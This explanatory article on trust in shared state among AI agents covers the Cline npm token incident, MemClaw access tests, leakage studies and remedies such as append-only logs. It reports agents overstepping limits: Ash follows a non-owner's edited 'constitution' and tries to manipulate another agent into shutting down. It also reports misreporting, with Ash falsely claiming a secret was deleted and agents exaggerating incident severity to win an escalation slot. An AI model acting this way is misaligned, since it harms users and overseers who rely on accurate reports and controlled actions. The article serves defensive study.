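The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan in *Clinejection* (2026), says he reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times. Cline acted only after he published his findings on 9 February. It removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

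The next day, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials for publishing Cline, and he forwarded the information to the company. On 11 February, Cline told him that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that earlier ones were "revoked and no longer valid". On 17 February, someone used one of the old credentials, a token for the npm package registry, to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

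The new version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, the assistant program from the earlier cases. It was available for about eight hours. Cline found no malicious code in it, but users who installed it got software they hadn't asked for.

Cline had deleted the wrong token on 9 February. Its staff had checked the deletion on npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. This resembles the blank comment form that misled Opus 4.5, because the page would have looked the same whether or not the exposed token still worked. Testing the exposed token would have revealed the mistake.

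On 11 February, Cline told Khan that it had also audited its published versions and found no unauthorized ones. This was correct, but the audit showed only that nobody had used the token to publish anything yet.

Khan found signs of tampering in several nightly release runs, which supports the cache explanation. But he writes that it is unclear whether the tampering began with the issue-sorting agent, although that was the intruder's most obvious way in.

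Cline reports these changes:

- It removed the issue-sorting workflows and will limit any future automation of this kind to read-only work without shell access.
- It stopped using the cache in every workflow that handles publishing credentials.
- It replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that verifies the identity of the GitHub workflow publishing a release. Each version now carries a signed statement linking it to a workflow run and a commit in the source code.
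- Staff who replace a credential must verify the change against the credential itself, for example by testing that the old one no longer works.

The first two changes break the chain that ran through the cache. The third makes credentials harder to steal and unauthorized versions easier to recognize, but it wouldn't by itself make a shared cache safe. If someone corrupted a cached file and the proper workflow built a release from it, the signed statement would still name the right workflow run and commit.

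### Rules that someone else could edit

In another case from Agents of Chaos, a researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded the agent to help write a "constitution" of rules for running its Discord server. They kept the text in a GitHub Gist that the researcher could edit, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory file.

The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash to check the constitution, Ash emailed Flux, trying to manipulate it into shutting down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when asked to enforce it. One of them was Natalie Shapira, whose secret Ash had earlier claimed to have deleted.

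Ash also sent the link to Jarvis and explained the rules, although nobody had asked it to. If Jarvis had adopted them, the researcher could have influenced a second agent with each edit.

Shapira and colleagues say the failure occurred partly because Ash couldn't detect that a non-owner was changing its rules. Checking the memory file wouldn't have revealed the changes, because the link in it stayed the same while the linked text changed. An operator tracing influence on an agent therefore has to include documents that the agent's private files link to.

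Ash could have saved the text its owner had approved, or a link to that revision, and asked the owner before adopting a later version. This would have delayed legitimate changes, and it would have helped only if the owner had read the first version carefully, because the researcher's influence began with the proposal to write a constitution, before anyone added a holiday.

### Measuring who can read shared memory

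Companies now sell memory services that let many agents store and search for facts. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one such service, MemClaw, on 30 May 2026. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes MemClaw, so this is not an independent audit, though they report several unflattering results.

MemClaw divides its users into tenants, which are typically separate customer organizations. Within a tenant, agents belong to groups called fleets, and a record can be available to the whole tenant, one fleet or one agent. The experiment used four fleets of six agents each. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one available to its fleet and one available only to itself.

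Each of the 24 agents then tried to get all eight secrets, for a total of 192 attempts. The access rules should have allowed 28 of these and refused 164. When the agents requested records by identifier, the 164 that should have been refused all succeeded.

That result overstates the problem, because the test used a key with access to everything in the tenant. A smaller test with keys for individual agents found the real fault. An agent with permission to read only its own fleet's records requested one from another fleet and received it. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code for reading a record checked only the tenant, not the fleet.

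The operator fixed this the next day. In a retest, the service refused all 36 requests from agents that lacked permission to read other fleets' records and allowed all 36 from agents that had it. It now answers a forbidden request with a 404, as GitHub does for private repositories.

Search leaked less, but when agents searched for each secret with a filter for their own fleet, 72 of the 164 forbidden searches (43.9%) still found it. These searches also used the tenant-wide key, so they show that the filter was unreliable but not what an agent with its own key would have found. In another part of the study, none of 80 searches gave an agent a fact from another fleet, so the 43.9% rate may depend heavily on the records and search terms used.

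| Boundary | Reading by identifier, 30 May | Search, 30 May | Reading by identifier, 31 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between tenants | Reported as enforced, but not tested | Reported as enforced, but not tested | Reported as enforced, but not tested |
| Between fleets | Not enforced | Partly enforced | Enforced |
| Between agents in a fleet | Not enforced | Partly enforced | Reported as enforced |

These tests measured who could read records but did not try unauthorized changes. For an agent that relies on a shared record, who can write or change it matters at least as much as who can read it.

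Agents can also share too much even when every access rule works. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examined 4,979 runs with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. Sensitive data that the task did not require appeared in shared memory at a rate of 46.7% and in final answers at a rate of 27.2%. This standard is strict because it counts data that agents passed only to other agents in the same system.

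El Yagoubi and colleagues report that checking only final answers misses 41.7% of violations. That figure appears to be the difference between the share of runs with any leak (68.9%) and the share with a leak in the final answer (27.2%). If so, checking only final answers misses about 61% of the runs that leaked.

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, found that adding agents to a workflow exposed data to unauthorized agents in up to 52.2% of cases. The rate was 0% in their simplest layout, which had no added agents to receive anything. They also built a filter that checks who will receive a piece of data before removing it. It preserved 94.1% of authorized disclosures, compared with 20.5% for a simpler filter that removed everything sensitive. About 29% of unauthorized disclosures still got through the new filter, mostly because it didn't recognize the data as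 sensitive.

### A status note as evidence

Suppose Maya's agent finds the note "job 12 passed" in a shared file. If only the build system can write to that file, the note is as reliable as a report from the build system. If 20 agents can write to it, the note may come from an agent that confused job 12 with job 21, or one that copied the claim from a stranger's message. The note is identical in both cases, so the agent can judge it only if it knows who could have written it.

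Maya can also use the arrow method backwards, starting from the file and listing every agent that can write to it, then everyone who can write to something those agents read.

The agent that last wrote a record may not be the original source of the information in it. In the shop, a customer might email, "You already paid refund 881, so please pay the other one." The intake agent records "refund 881 paid" in the Requests folder, and the accounts agent copies this into a summary without checking the bank. The intake agent later reads the summary and tells a colleague that accounts has confirmed the payment. The accounts agent did write the summary, and two agents seem to agree, but the only evidence of payment is the customer's email.

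An agent can also falsify a record that it is supposed to maintain. In Kanchi's security setting, the shared escalation slot went to the agent with the most severe incident, so an agent could push the other out of the slot by exaggerating the severity of its own incident. Neither of Kanchi's enforcement methods stopped this, because the record belonged to the agent, the agent had permission to change it, and there was no doubt about who made the change.

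A true note can become false when conditions change. MemClaw marks an older record as outdated when a newer one contradicts it, and did so in all 90 cases where it had accepted both records. But it rejected 206 of the test's 400 writes as duplicates, partly because the test used repetitive wording. The service may also reject a correction from "job 12 passed" to "job 12 failed" because the two texts are nearly the same. If the agent ignores the resulting error, the old status stays in place for everyone else.

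Maya's agent can avoid most of these problems by using the note only to find the job and then reading its status from the build system.

### Separate stores, recorded authors and append-only logs

Agents can't always check the original system, so operators also need ways to make shared records more reliable.

Separate stores offer the strongest protection because they remove the path between two agents. For release processes, Khan recommends that workflows with publishing credentials stop using caches, which he estimates save only a few minutes of build time. Separation is more disruptive when agents need each other's results, as in the shop.

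A simpler option is to give each agent a file that only it can write to but the others can read. Readers then know which agent wrote the file, as long as agents don't share accounts or keys. An agent can still leak secrets through its file, and agents can't directly correct one another's mistakes.

If many agents must write to the same store, the store can label each entry with its author. The system has to supply that label rather than take it from the entry's text. Otherwise, an entry beginning "from the release manager" could pass for one the release manager wrote. Bhattarai and Vu argue that a component outside the model should attach and verify the label.

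When an agent uses its own key, MemClaw discards any name the agent supplies and records the one tied to the key. Margalit and colleagues tested the service with 50 chains of four records, each derived from the one before, and it returned the right author for every record. Retrieving one record took a median of 0.29 seconds, and tracing a whole chain took about 1.2 seconds. This shows that the service preserves names, but in the test, no agent tried to write under another's name.

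MemClaw also lets highly trusted agents reassign a record, which changes the agent named on it. An agent relying on that field could mistake the new owner for the author. Keeping the original author in a separate field that nobody can edit would prevent this.

An append-only log keeps earlier entries when someone adds a new one, so a reader can see that "job 12 passed" came after "job 12 failed" and ask why. The system has to stop anyone from changing or deleting existing entries. Shapira and colleagues describe OpenClaw's daily logs as append-only, but the agents in their study could modify all of their own files. In one case, someone posing as an agent's owner got it to delete its memory files. A hash chain can expose such changes if someone keeps a recent hash elsewhere, but recovering deleted entries requires a backup.

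Append-only logs also keep data that should be deleted. If an agent writes a customer's medical details in the log, every later reader may see them, and the operator can't remove them without breaking the append-only rule. It is safer to keep sensitive data in a separate store and put only a reference to it in the log.

| Remedy | What it adds | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
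| Separate stores | Removes the path between two agents | Leakage through another shared resource | Repeated work, and no direct sharing |
| One writer per file | Identifies the author by permission | False notes by that writer, and secrets read by others | Other agents can't correct the file |
| Recorded authorship | Shows which agent wrote each entry | False or copied claims | A separate identity for each agent, and time to trace sources |
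| Append-only log | Preserves earlier entries | False entries, and secrets that stay readable | More storage, and difficulty deleting data |

The build system could record job statuses in an append-only file that all the agents can read but only the build system can write to. Maya's agent would then know where each status came from and could see when it had changed. If agents needed to leave comments, they could put them in a second file that records each author, and the release process could ignore that file when deciding what to publish.
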